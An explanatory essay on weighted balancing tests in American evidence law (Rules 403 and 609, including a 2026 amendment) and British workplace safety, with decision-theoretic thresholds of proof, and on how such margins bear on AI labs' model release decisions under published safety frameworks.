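# Weighted balancing tests in courts and regulation, and what they offer AI release decisions

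## What a weighted balancing test is

A balancing test is a rule for deciding a question by comparing two considerations, usually the good an action would do and the harm it might cause. In the simplest version, the heavier side wins. Under many of the rules that courts and regulators apply, one side must outweigh the other by some margin to win. Such a rule is called a weighted balancing test, or asymmetric threshold. Judges and safety regulators have used these tests for decades. AI companies now use similar language when they decide whether to release a new model, but it is unclear whether different people would apply that language in the same way, or whether an outsider could check that they had.

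An adverb usually sets how far one side must outweigh the other. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is "substantially outweighed" by a danger such as unfair prejudice (Justia, *2013 US Code*, 2013). In British workplace safety, an employer who wants to skip a safety measure must show that its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for its own staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, OpenAI does not release a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. OpenAI's standard includes a risk but nothing to weigh against it, so it is a balancing test only if someone weighs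 the risk against something else when deciding what counts as "sufficiently".

### The formula

Suppose that someone can express the harm and the benefit of an action in the same unit. A weighted test that leans towards the action then reads:

Block the action only if harm > k × benefit, where k is greater than 1.

The number k is the weighting factor: how many times larger one side must be than the other before the outcome changes. At k = 1 the rule is an ordinary balancing test. Rule 403 has this blocking form, with the admission of a piece of evidence as the action. A test that leans towards caution turns the comparison round:

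Allow the action only if benefit > k × harm, where k is again greater than 1.

If an action has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 15, and k is 2, the blocking form lets it go ahead, because the harm would have to exceed 20 to stop it. The allowing form stops it, because the benefit would have to exceed 30. The outcomes are opposite even though the facts and k are the same. An unweighted test would also stop the action, since 15 is more than 10. With k = 2, the choice of form decides the outcome whenever the harm is between half the benefit and twice the benefit, and a larger k widens that range.

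The same rule can take either form, depending on which step we treat as the action. If the action is fitting a guard to a machine, the British rule excuses the employer only if the cost exceeds k times the safety gained, which is the blocking form. If the action is running the machine without a guard, the rule permits it only if the money saved exceeds k times the added risk, which is the allowing form. The inequality is the same in both, so which way a weighted test leans depends on what happens to cases in the middle band. In this example, the employer must fit the guard in those cases.

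"Substantially" and "grossly" tell the reader that k is above 1. They do not tell the reader how far above.

### How much larger, and how certain

The margin is different from the standard of proof, though the two are easily confused. The standard of proof is how certain the decider must be, for example "more likely than not". Suppose an action has a known benefit of 10 and an uncertain harm, with a 60% chance of 25 and a 40% chance of 5. With k = 2 in the blocking form, the harm must exceed 20 to block the action. A decider who needs only to find this more likely than not will block it, because the chance is 60%. A decider who must be 90% sure will allow it, as will one who uses the average harm of 17. A rule that specifies k but no standard of proof can be read in any of these three ways.

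The best-known answer to how certain a decider should be comes from the American law professor John Kaplan, whose article "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" (1968) treated a verdict as a choice between two possible mistakes. Cullison reached the same idea independently a year later. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out the derivation for a criminal trial. In it, p is the probability that the defendant is guilty, A is the harm of acting wrongly (convicting an innocent person), and N is the harm of wrongly failing to act (acquitting a guilty one).

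- A conviction is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A.
- An acquittal is a mistake only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected cost is p × N.
- Conviction is the cheaper choice when p × N > (1 − p) × A.
- Rearranged, that is p > A / (A + N).

The certainty needed to act is the harm of acting wrongly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly failing to act. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the certainty needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91%. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) collects several other proposed ratios.

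| Wrongful convictions count as | Ratio from | Certainty needed to convict |
|---|---|---|
| equally bad | the UK's Criminal Law Revision Committee | 50% |
| 2 times as bad | Voltaire | 67% |
| 10 times as bad | Blackstone | 91% |
| 100 times as bad | Benjamin Franklin | 99% |

As the weight given to a wrongful conviction increases, the threshold of proof rises steeply at first and then hardly at all. Franklin considered a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as Blackstone did, yet the proof he should require is only eight percentage points higher.

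The formula also gives a reason for the lower standard in civil cases. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* point out that someone loses money whichever way a court decides a damages dispute, whereas a criminal court can decline to punish the defendant without punishing anyone else. If the two errors in a civil case are about equally harmful, the threshold falls to about 50%. The reasoning also applies outside courts. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, notes that organisations set burdens of proof for their internal decisions too, including "product launches".

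Kaplan's formula counts the two errors but ignores the two correct verdicts, and Jellema explains that including them can change his figure substantially. The threshold then depends on the gap in value between the correct and mistaken verdicts, for an innocent defendant and for a guilty one. In one set of values that Jellema takes from the legal scholar Lillquist, a correct acquittal scores 0, a correct conviction 1, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. The gap is 10 for an innocent defendant and 2 for a guilty one, so the threshold is 10/12, or 83%. Proposals that all accept the ten-to-one ratio give thresholds from 55% to 95%, depending on how they score correct verdicts.

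Jellema treats Blackstone's ratio as a statement about how bad each error is, which is the only reading the formula needs. People also read it as a target for how often each error should happen, with ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Jellema doesn't use that reading because a threshold cannot ensure such a ratio. The mix of errors depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence against them is, and the standard of proof controls neither.

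Lawyers have deeper objections. Ligertwood imagines a man charged with one burglary during a local spate of them. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, a cold calculation might treat convicting him as a small harm, because he has a criminal record and no job. The formula would then convict on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed a jury to do. Ligertwood found that practice in Australian civil cases was closer to Kaplan. In a 1938 divorce case, Justice Dixon held that the gravity of a finding's consequences must affect whether a court is satisfied that the fact is proved. Tribe went further than Ligertwood in *Trial by Mathematics*, concluding that mathematical methods would conflict too sharply with other values for courts to use them generally, even if they made trials more accurate.

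### Why anyone would set k away from 1

Kaplan's 91% threshold follows from the unequal harms his juror assigns to the two errors, not from a weighting factor. The juror compares expected harms one for one, which is k = 1. Adding a k of 2 in the defendant's favour would raise the threshold to 20/21, or about 95%. Anyone who proposes a margin "because wrongful convictions are so much worse" should check that their estimate of harm doesn't already include that difference.

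A decider with accurate estimates of everything that matters would get the most value at k = 1, because that allows only the actions whose benefit exceeds their harm. Any other k leads to some wrong decisions, so a margin needs a defence. In the example above, the blocking form let through an action that did 5 more harm than good. If the benefit were 15 and the harm 10, the allowing form would forbid an action with a net benefit of 5. HSE openly accepts this kind of loss. In its account of British law, an employer may have to adopt a safety measure whose costs exceed its benefits.

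One defence is that assessors tend to underestimate harm. Suppose they find only half of it. If they estimate the harm at 8 and the benefit is 10, an unweighted test allows an action whose true harm is 16. Requiring the benefit to exceed twice the estimated harm corrects this error. There is some reason to expect the same error with AI models. OpenAI regards any one-time test of what a model can do as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release. Where possible, it is better to correct the estimate itself, because a blanket k of 2 also doubles harm estimates that were already accurate.

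Irreversible harm is another reason for a margin in favour of waiting. A company that wrongly holds a model back can still release it a month later, but one that wrongly publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get the copies back. Waiting has value because it keeps both choices open. An assessor who counted that value could return to k = 1, but assessors often leave it out, and the margin is a rough substitute. This matters for the harms that AI safety policies cover, since one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability closely is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

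Rights could justify a margin even if every estimate were perfect. An innocent defendant has a claim against conviction that a gain in public order does not simply cancel. A worker who may lose a hand bears the harm while the employer keeps the savings. Someone who takes these claims seriously may deny that the aim is to maximise net benefit. A utilitarian would reply that violating a right is one more harm, and that k can return to 1 once that harm is counted at its proper size. Philosophers have not settled this argument, but a regulator can write "grossly" into a rule without settling it.

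Another reason to require a margin is distrust of the decider. This probably applies most directly to AI labs, since a lab estimates the dangers of a product that it wants to sell. A self-serving estimate is most likely to change the result in a close call, and a margin removes close calls. But this protection is weak, because a company that convinces itself to double its estimate of the benefit cancels out a k of 2. The alternative is to have someone else check the estimate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside organisation that reviews the company's risk reports may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

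### Who must prove the balance, and who checks it

A burden of proof is one party's duty to establish a point, and that party loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Radford, in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, quotes the US Supreme Court on a libel case: where the court cannot find out whether a statement was true, the burden is "dispositive", meaning that it decides the case. The default outcome is what happens if nobody proves anything. In a criminal trial the defendant is acquitted, and under the British safety rule the employer adopts the measure. A burden of proof and a margin both favour one side, but the burden decides a case only when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, while a margin can change the result even when everyone knows every figure, as with the 10 and the 15.

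Discretion is the range of outcomes a decider may choose among without being overturned by a higher body. The standard of review is how closely the higher body examines the decision. An appeal court may decide the question afresh, or it may ask only whether a reasonable judge could have reached the same decision. Looser review gives the decider wider discretion and makes the value of k that the rule's drafters intended matter less.

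### What an AI lab decides when it releases a model

Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this external deployment and distinguishes it from research and from use by the company's own staff. Labs make release decisions under a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework and 11 other companies have followed. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the lab must add safeguards, and names the people who judge the residual risk, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or their designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision. At Anthropic,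 the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company must explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". If their case relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose, the board and a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written to meet Californian and European law, forbids deployment when residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels and requires a written justification for accepting the risk that remains. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, was under way.

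## Rule 403: excluding relevant evidence from American trials

Lawyers in American trials often object that a piece of evidence, though relevant, would do more harm than good. Rule 403 gives the judge a weighted balancing test for these objections. Under the rule, a judge "may exclude relevant evidence if its probative value is substantially outweighed" by any of several listed dangers. Probative value is how much the evidence helps prove a fact that matters in the case. The dangers, in Justia's copy of the rule, are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition. Tanford (1989), in *A Political-choice Approach to Limiting Prejudicial Evidence*, counted 25 states that had copied the federal wording and five that had altered it. Alaska had dropped "substantially", which makes the test unweighted.

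This is the blocking form, with k above 1, and the objecting side carries the burden. According to Lewis (1989), in *Proof and Prejudice*, that side must convince the judge that the danger is greater "by a wide margin", so the judge admits the evidence when the balance is in doubt.

The word "may" gives judges a second layer of discretion, because they can admit evidence even after finding that its danger substantially outweighs its value. The drafters had first made exclusion mandatory for prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury, and optional only for wasted time. A history of that change is attached to *Erazo, Alex* (Hervey, 2004), a dissenting opinion from Texas's highest criminal court. The Justice Department objected in 1971 that appeal courts would have to reverse a trial judge whenever they disagreed with the result. Senator John McClellan saw no reason to draw a line "that no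 one will be able to trace in practice". The drafters gave way. Tanford notes that one federal appeal court later read "may" as allowing trial judges to set the written test aside and decide for themselves.

### A ruling, step by step

Avery's *Prejudice vs. Probative Value, Philadelphia Style* (2006) teaches the rule with a scene from the film *Philadelphia*. Andrew Beckett, a lawyer with AIDS, is suing his old firm because he believes the partners fired him after noticing lesions on his face. His lawyer asks him to take off his shirt in court and show the jury similar lesions on his chest. A judge would work through the request roughly as follows.

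1. **Objection.** The firm's lawyer objects that the display would unfairly influence the jury.
2. **Probative value.** The judge asks what the display would prove. It would show what the partners saw, and so whether they could have guessed that Beckett was ill.
3. **Unfair prejudice.** The drafters defined this as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Avery finds that students keep confusing it with evidence that simply hurts the other side. Jurors' shock at the lesions is arguably fair, because the case is about how people react to them. Their pity as a dying man struggles with his buttons is not, because he is suing over his job and not his health.
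4. **Less harmful alternatives.** A photograph of the lesions might prove the same point without the undressing.
5. **Limiting instruction.** The judge considers whether it would help to tell the jurors to use the evidence for one purpose only, such as deciding what the partners could have noticed.
6. **Weighing.** The judge asks whether the remaining danger substantially outweighs the remaining value.
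7. **Ruling.** The judge admits the evidence or excludes it. If it is excluded, Beckett's lawyer can offer the photograph instead.

The judge in the film thinks for a moment and says "I'll allow it". Avery, who tried cases for 28 years, expects that most real judges would do the same because it seems only fair to let Beckett's side answer, a reason the rule doesn't mention. The firm's lawyer had just held up a mirror and made Beckett admit that he could not see the one lesion on his face.

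### Scoring a photograph

Indiana University's *Rule 403*, an online exercise for law students, assigns numbers to probative value and prejudicial effect. A man on trial for rape claims that the sex was consensual and offers a photograph of himself and his accuser at a party a year earlier, holding what look like alcoholic drinks. If both agree that they had met before, the instructor gives the photograph a probative value of 1 out of 10. If she says that they had never met, the value rises to 5, because the photograph undermines her account. The instructor scores its prejudicial effect at 1, or "Maybe a 2", and would admit it even if the ratio of prejudice to probative value were 2 to 1. That implies a k of at least 2, but the exercise gives no upper limit.

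Students then score other photographs of the pair, including one from a spring-break party, with a warning that different judges may score them differently. The invented scores below show how small a difference can change the result.

| | Reads "substantially" as | Probative value | Unfair prejudice | Prejudice must exceed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | more than 2 times | 3 | 5 | 6 | Admit |
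| Judge 2 | more than 2 times | 2 | 5 | 4 | Exclude |
| Judge 3 | more than 3 times | 2 | 5 | 6 | Admit |

Judges 1 and 2 interpret the rule the same way and differ by only one point on the photograph's value, yet they reach opposite rulings. Judges 1 and 3 disagree about both the photograph's value and the rule, but both admit the photograph, so someone who saw only their rulings would think they agreed.

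The scale also affects the result. In its answer to another problem from the same course, Indiana University first tells students that the judge "can rule any way he or she wants". It then scores a demonstration of a plaintiff's injuries at 9 and concludes that "no amount of prejudicial effect" could substantially outweigh a value that high. With k at 2, this is true of anything scoring 5 or more, but only because the scale stops at 10. Rule 403 sets no upper limit on prejudice.

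There is some evidence that real decision-makers disagree as these invented ones do. Tanford cites a 1983 study by Teitelbaum, Sutton-Barbere and Johnson in which lawyers, standing in for judges, disagreed widely about how prejudicial various pieces of evidence were. They disagreed most about a civil defendant's wealth and a criminal defendant's record of related offences. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, reports a later experiment in which 73 sitting judges read the same file and ruled on whether to admit an injured plaintiff's old fraud conviction. Sixty-one excluded it and 12 admitted it. They were applying Rule 609, a related test for old convictions that involves the same kind of weighing.

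### Comparing the evidence with its substitutes

The US Supreme Court settled how judges should handle the fourth step, less harmful alternatives, in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). After a fight in which at least one shot was fired, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a firearm despite an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction so that the jury would not learn it was for an assault causing serious bodily injury. The prosecutors refused, the trial judge let them show the jury the full record, and the jury convicted him.

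In the judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Souter describes two ways to weigh a piece of evidence. A judge could treat it as "an island" and consider only its own value and danger. Or the judge could also consider the available substitutes, and discount the evidence's value if a safer one would prove the same point. The Court chose the second approach by five votes to four, because otherwise a lawyer could always start with the most inflammatory version of the evidence, knowing that the worst outcome was having to use a milder one.

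Suppose the record of the assault scores 8 for proving that Old Chief was a felon and 5 for prejudice. Considered alone, it would easily be allowed as evidence. But his admission proves the same thing without the risk of prejudice, so the record adds a value of about zero, and the prejudice outweighs that whatever the size of k. The Court held that exclusion was the only reasonable conclusion and that the trial judge had abused his discretion by allowing the record.

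The majority kept the exception narrow. Prosecutors may normally refuse a defendant's offer to concede a point, because jurors need a coherent account of what happened. As Justice Souter wrote, "A syllogism is not a story." A felony record is different because it establishes a legal status and is not part of the story of the alleged crime. Justice O'Connor argued in dissent that Congress had written the offence so that only certain felonies count, and must therefore have expected jurors to learn which felony the defendant had been convicted of.

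*Old Chief* produced something close to a fixed rule for one kind of evidence. In *Sprint v. Mendelsohn* (2008), the Court made clear that such rules are the exception. Ellen Mendelsohn sued Sprint for age discrimination after losing her job in company-wide layoffs. She wanted five former employees to testify that other supervisors there had discriminated against them too. The trial judge's order excluded this testimony in two sentences. The appeal court took the order to mean that such testimony is never admissible, did its own weighing and ordered the judge to let the witnesses testify.

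The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. In FindLaw's text of the ruling, Justice Thomas writes that the admissibility of this sort of testimony depends on the facts, including how closely the other employees' experience relates to the plaintiff's. The trial judge should do the weighing first, "explicitly and on the record", and a blanket rule would have been an abuse of discretion. The Court sent the case back to the trial judge for an explanation, about six years after Mendelsohn lost her job.

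*Sprint* makes individual rulings easier to examine, but it also rules out the simplest way to make them consistent, deciding once how to treat a category of evidence. The Court also told appeals courts not to presume a mistake when a trial judge's order is ambiguous, so a judge who gives two sentences of reasons is more likely to be asked to clarify them than to be reversed.

### What an appeal court checks

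Appeal courts review Rule 403 rulings for abuse of discretion, so they can uphold a ruling they would not have made themselves. The Texas courts ask whether the ruling fell within "the zone of reasonable disagreement". According to a legal commentary that Hervey quotes, the review is mainly procedural, in that the appeal court makes sure the trial judge weighed the two sides but does not second-guess a careful weighing. In a 1994 case, *Cooley v. Carmike Cinemas*, a federal appeal court said it would often affirm a judge's decision on evidence "either way". Judges 1 and 2 in the table could therefore both expect their rulings to be upheld on appeal.

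*Erazo*, the Texas case in which Hervey dissented, is one of the exceptions. A jury had convicted a man of murdering his pregnant girlfriend. At sentencing, the prosecution offered an autopsy photograph of the unborn child. After a short exchange at the bench, the trial judge found that its value outweighed any prejudicial effect and admitted it. A first appeal court upheld the ruling, but the state's highest criminal court held that the judge should have kept the photograph out because it encouraged jurors to decide on emotion. Hervey and two colleagues applied the same rule to the same photograph and disagreed. They thought the emotion came from what the defendant had done, so it was not unfair, and that the trial judge had done the weighing the rule requires.

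Nobody seems to have published a reversal rate for Rule 403 alone. The nearest figure covers all evidence errors. Wistrich and colleagues cite a study by the law professor Margaret Berger, who found that 30 federal trial verdicts were reversed for such errors in 1990, 16 for admitting evidence and 14 for excluding it. Federal courts then held about 20,000 trials a year, so this is roughly one reversal for every 670 trials. The rate among appealed verdicts must be higher, but Berger's figure does not give it.

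The record is even more one-sided for photographs. Tanford cites a Texas court that in 1983 could find no reversal in eleven years over pictures of a crime scene or a victim's body, and a manual reporting no Indiana decision in 25 years that disapproved of admitting photographs of a crime victim. Avery warns students that textbooks mislead by including a reversal of this kind, because the chance of winning such an appeal is "remote".

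These low numbers are weak evidence that trial judges rule consistently. An appeals court that would accept either admitting or excluding the evidence will reverse few rulings, however much trial judges disagree. It will also let a verdict stand if it considers the trial judge's mistake harmless.

### Whether people can disregard what they have heard

A limiting instruction works only if jurors can use evidence for one purpose and ignore it for another. Judges have a harder task in trials without a jury, because the same judge who looks at evidence and excludes it must then decide the case without considering it.

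Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 judges at five judicial training conferences. For each scenario, one group of judges decided a case, and another group decided the same case with a piece of inadmissible information added. In most scenarios, the second group first ruled on whether they could use the information. The table compares judges who never saw the information with judges who saw it and either excluded it or knew it was inadmissible.

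| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Ruled for plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
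| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant revealed under a cooperation deal | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |

The judges did better in two other scenarios. They ignored a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer, and they did not let what a search had found sway their decision about whether the police had good reason to search.

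One weakness is that the right-hand column leaves out judges who admitted the information, so the groups are no longer strictly random. This does not explain the results. Of all 48 judges who saw the sexual history, whatever they ruled, 8 (17%) convicted. A more serious limit here is that most of these exclusions protect something other than accuracy, such as privacy or frank negotiation. The fraud conviction is the closest to Rule 403, because the law keeps it out for fear of prejudice, but it had one of the smaller effects, which fell just short of statistical significance. All the judges were also deciding short written cases with nothing at stake.

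*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for excluding the evidence. When the judge overruled an objection, the evidence carried extra weight, so a lawyer who objects and loses may be worse off than one who stays silent.

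In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) gave 1,432 people in the United States an ambiguous theft case to decide online. Some also learned that the defendant had an earlier conviction, and others heard evidence from an illegal wiretap. The researchers expected the conviction to bias people strongly, but in repeated attempts they found no significant increase in guilty verdicts. The wiretap evidence significantly increased guilty verdicts on the first attempt. They also tried four remedies, from a plain instruction to ignore the evidence to a cash bonus for matching the majority verdict of people who had never heard it. These reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

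The wiretap result has little bearing on Rule 403, since courts exclude illegal recordings because of how the police got them, not because they mislead. The null result on prior convictions matters more, because the majority in *Old Chief* assumed that evidence of an earlier crime can unfairly sway jurors towards convicting. The result does not refute that assumption, since Engel's participants decided alone rather than discussing the case as a jury, and earlier experiments with mock jurors, listed by Wistrich and colleagues, found that a criminal record made conviction more likely. But if specialist researchers can misjudge how prejudicial a prior conviction is, a judge with half a minute to rule can misjudge it too.

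### Vague standards or a better view

Tanford, a law professor at Indiana University, calls the rule's central demand "incoherent" because judges must balance an uncertain amount of one thing against an uncertain amount of another, with no common unit. Courts also disagree about what prejudice is, and Tanford finds five meanings in use, from stirring up emotion to wasting time. As a result, rulings vary. One court let a jury hear that a defendant in an arson dispute had collected insurance on earlier fires, while another thought similar evidence too prejudicial and was reversed by a higher court. Such pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because no two trials have the same facts. The lawyers who disagreed about the same items of evidence give Tanford's argument stronger support.

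Others had already tried to replace the balancing test with fixed rules or wider discretion. John Henry Wigmore, the leading evidence scholar of the early twentieth century, devoted more than 400 sections of a treatise to specific situations. Tanford considers that unworkable because nobody can write a rule in advance for every diary entry or wedding photograph. In the 1940s Edmund Morgan proposed leaving prejudice entirely to the trial judge, with no ruling counting as precedent. No state adopted the model code that contained this idea. Tanford wants appeal courts to choose openly between the competing values and set out principles for trial judges to follow.

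The usual defence of the present system is that trial judges can see things that appeal courts cannot. They watch the witnesses and the jury, know what other evidence has come in, and must rule on the spot. One federal court called this "the superiority of his nether position". This is a good reason to defer to a trial judge's estimate of how a tearful witness affected the courtroom, but a much weaker reason to defer on a photograph, which looks the same on appeal. It is no reason to let each judge decide how much "substantially" means. Appeal courts could set that margin themselves and still leave the estimates to trial judges, but they have given little help. *The Supreme Court, 1996 Term* (1997), a commentary on *Old Chief*, noted that the Court had avoided detailed guidance on how to apply the rule. Neither *Old Chief* nor *Sprint* gives a figure for the margin.

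Lewis objects to the direction of the margin more than to its vagueness. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Lewis argues that Rule 403 undercuts this protection, because it lets in doubtful evidence against defendants and leaves them with most of the risk of error. In criminal cases, Lewis would require the prosecution to show that the value of its evidence substantially outweighs the danger. If evidence has a value of 6 and a danger of 4, and k is 2, the present rule admits it because the danger does not exceed 12, but Lewis's version would exclude it because the value does not exceed 8. Federal courts already apply a reversed test of this kind to some old convictions under Rule 609.

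## Prior convictions as evidence: changing who must prove the balance

Rule 609 covers impeachment by conviction, in which a lawyer tells jurors about a witness's criminal record to suggest that the witness is lying. The lawyer is trying to prove a tendency to deceive (Miller, 2014). The danger is that when the witness is a defendant on trial for burglary and has an earlier burglary conviction, jurors may decide instead that he has committed burglary again.

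The rule has three balancing tests, and which one applies depends on who the witness is and how old the conviction is. In the table, V is the conviction's value as evidence of lying, P is the prejudice it would cause, and "substantially" means twice as much.

| | Recent felony, ordinary witness | Recent felony, criminal defendant who testifies | Conviction over ten years old, any witness |
|---|---|---|---|
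| Test | Exclude if prejudice substantially outweighs value (Rule 403) | Admit if value outweighs prejudice | Admit only if value substantially outweighs prejudice |
| Who must prove it | The side objecting | The prosecution | The side offering the conviction |
| Default outcome | Admit | Exclude | Exclude |
| Formula | Exclude if P > 2 × V | Admit if V > P | Admit if V > 2 × P |
| Ruling if V is 5 and P is 4 | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
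| Value needed if P is 4 | 2 or more | More than 4 | More than 8 |

Recent convictions for crimes of dishonesty, such as perjury, escape all three tests. The judge must admit them, however prejudicial they are.

For the same amount of prejudice, an old conviction needs about four times as much value as an ordinary witness's recent one, because the margin of 2 favors admitting the recent conviction but excluding the old one. In a real trial the scores would also change. A conviction from twelve years ago is weaker evidence of whether someone is honest today, and a record is more prejudicial when the witness is the defendant. A judge who lowers an old conviction's value score because of its age and then applies the strictest test is counting its age twice.

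Congress probably wanted that result. The Senate committee behind the test for old convictions expected judges to admit them "very rarely and only in exceptional circumstances". Judges can infer from that phrase roughly how often the test should be met, so it helps them more than the word "substantially" does in Rule 403. Even so, the judges Wistrich and colleagues asked about an old fraud conviction did not all agree.

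A balancing test also has to specify whom it protects from prejudice. The original Rule 609 weighed a conviction's value against its prejudicial effect "to the defendant", without saying whether that meant only a criminal defendant. In a 1989 case, a man named Green sued a company called Bock, whose lawyers used his convictions against him. Read literally, the rule counted only prejudice to Bock, and Green's convictions could not hurt Bock's case. The Supreme Court pointed out in its judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, that under this reading a judge would always have to admit a civil plaintiff's record. The Court decided that "defendant" meant a criminal defendant, which left witnesses in civil cases with no balancing test. The rulemakers then rewrote the rule, and the new text, printed in U.S. Reports' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, applies the protective test to "an accused"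 and Rule 403 to everyone else.

### How a list of factors weakened the defendant's test

The defendant's test has no adverb, so judges do not have to guess at a margin. They still have to estimate the value and the prejudice, and for this the federal courts adopted a list of five factors from cases older than the rule:

1. how much the earlier crime reveals about the defendant's honesty
2. how long ago the conviction was, and how the defendant has behaved since
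3. how similar the earlier crime is to the one now charged
4. how important it is for the jury to hear the defendant's account
5. how much the case depends on whether the defendant is believed.

Bellin's *Circumventing Congress* (2008) argues that this list undid the protection Congress had written into the rule, because courts gradually reinterpreted the factors until they routinely favoured admitting the conviction. The fourth and fifth factors show how this can happen. If the only evidence about a fight comes from the defendant and the alleged victim, the jury badly needs to hear the defendant, which is a reason to exclude a conviction that might keep him from testifying. But the case also depends on whether he is telling the truth, which is a reason to admit it. The same fact counts on both sides, so the fifth factor cancels the protection that the fourth should give him.

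The list doesn't weight its factors either. A judge who wants to admit a robbery conviction can stress the importance of credibility, and one who wants to exclude it can stress the conviction's similarity to the charge. Discussing all five factors makes a ruling look more disciplined than a bare statement that probative value outweighs prejudice, but it doesn't narrow the range of results much.

By 2024 Bellin wanted to delete Rule 609. In a proposed replacement for the official commentary, Bellin (2024) wrote that the rule had condensed "an unresolved policy debate into an amorphous balancing test". The debate is about whether a past felony is useful evidence about a person's honesty. Judges who disagree about that will weigh the same conviction differently under any formula.

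### Defendants who never testify

A defendant can avoid impeachment by not testifying, but then the jury never hears the defendant's account. John Blume examined this choice in *The Dilemma of the Criminal Defendant with a Prior Record* (2008), using the cases of people who were convicted and later cleared by DNA evidence. Roughly four in ten had not testified at trial. Many of them had criminal records and stayed silent because they feared what jurors would make of those records.

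This is good evidence against the common assumption that an innocent person will want to take the stand. It does not show that testifying would have saved those who stayed silent, since everyone in the sample was convicted, including those who testified. DNA exonerations also come mostly from rape and murder cases, so the share may be different for drug or gun charges. The deterrent depends on how defendants and their lawyers expect jurors to behave. Engel and colleagues found no significant effect from a prior conviction in their online experiments, but a defendant whose lawyer expects one will still stay silent.

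In *Luce v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must testify to challenge a Rule 609 ruling on appeal. Higher courts therefore don't review rulings that deter defendants from testifying. The few appeals come from defendants who testified anyway, and they reveal little about the rulings that did the most to deter testimony.

### The proposal to add "substantially"

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judges and lawyers who maintain the federal evidence rules, spent three years on this problem. It rejected proposals to delete Rule 609 or to bar every conviction that did not involve falsehood. It settled on what its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) called a "modest" change, adding one word so that the value of a defendant's recent conviction would have to "substantially" outweigh its prejudicial effect.

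Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the reasons for the change in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee's review of the case law found that many courts were misapplying the test. They were admitting convictions that closely resembled the new charge or were otherwise inflammatory, and *Luce* meant that appeal courts rarely corrected them. The committee hoped that a stricter test would make judges assess such convictions more carefully and would no longer deter defendants from testifying. Its draft commentary, quoted in a supportive comment from the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group (AAJ (2026)), adds that courts already know the phrase "substantially outweighs" from other evidence rules. Rule 403 shows, however, that courts can know the phrase and still disagree about how large a margin it requires.

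The new test only partly addresses the committee's complaint that judges were getting the scores wrong. With prejudice at 4 and k at 2, the current test admits a conviction whose value is above 4, and the new one would require a value above 8. Convictions scoring from 5 to 8 would change from admitted to excluded. But a judge who gives a burglary conviction a value of 9, because any felony seems to show dishonesty, would admit it under either test. A margin corrects for scoring errors only if they are smaller than the margin.

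The word might have more effect as a signal to judges. An opinion piece in Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* calls it a "not-so-subtle indication" that they should make this kind of impeachment harder. The piece adds that about 35 states follow the federal rules fully or largely, so the signal could also influence state courts. Judges would still decide for themselves how far to follow it.

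Almost all of the fifteen public comments were favourable, and the only critical one was about a separate change to how courts count the ten years. Another commenter wanted the committee to deal with *Luce*. Furman thought this change was too large to make without republishing the proposal, so the amendment would leave the shortage of appeals unchanged. In May 2026 the committee approved the amendment by seven votes to two, with the Justice Department in favour. The minutes record no discussion before the vote and no reasons for the two dissents.

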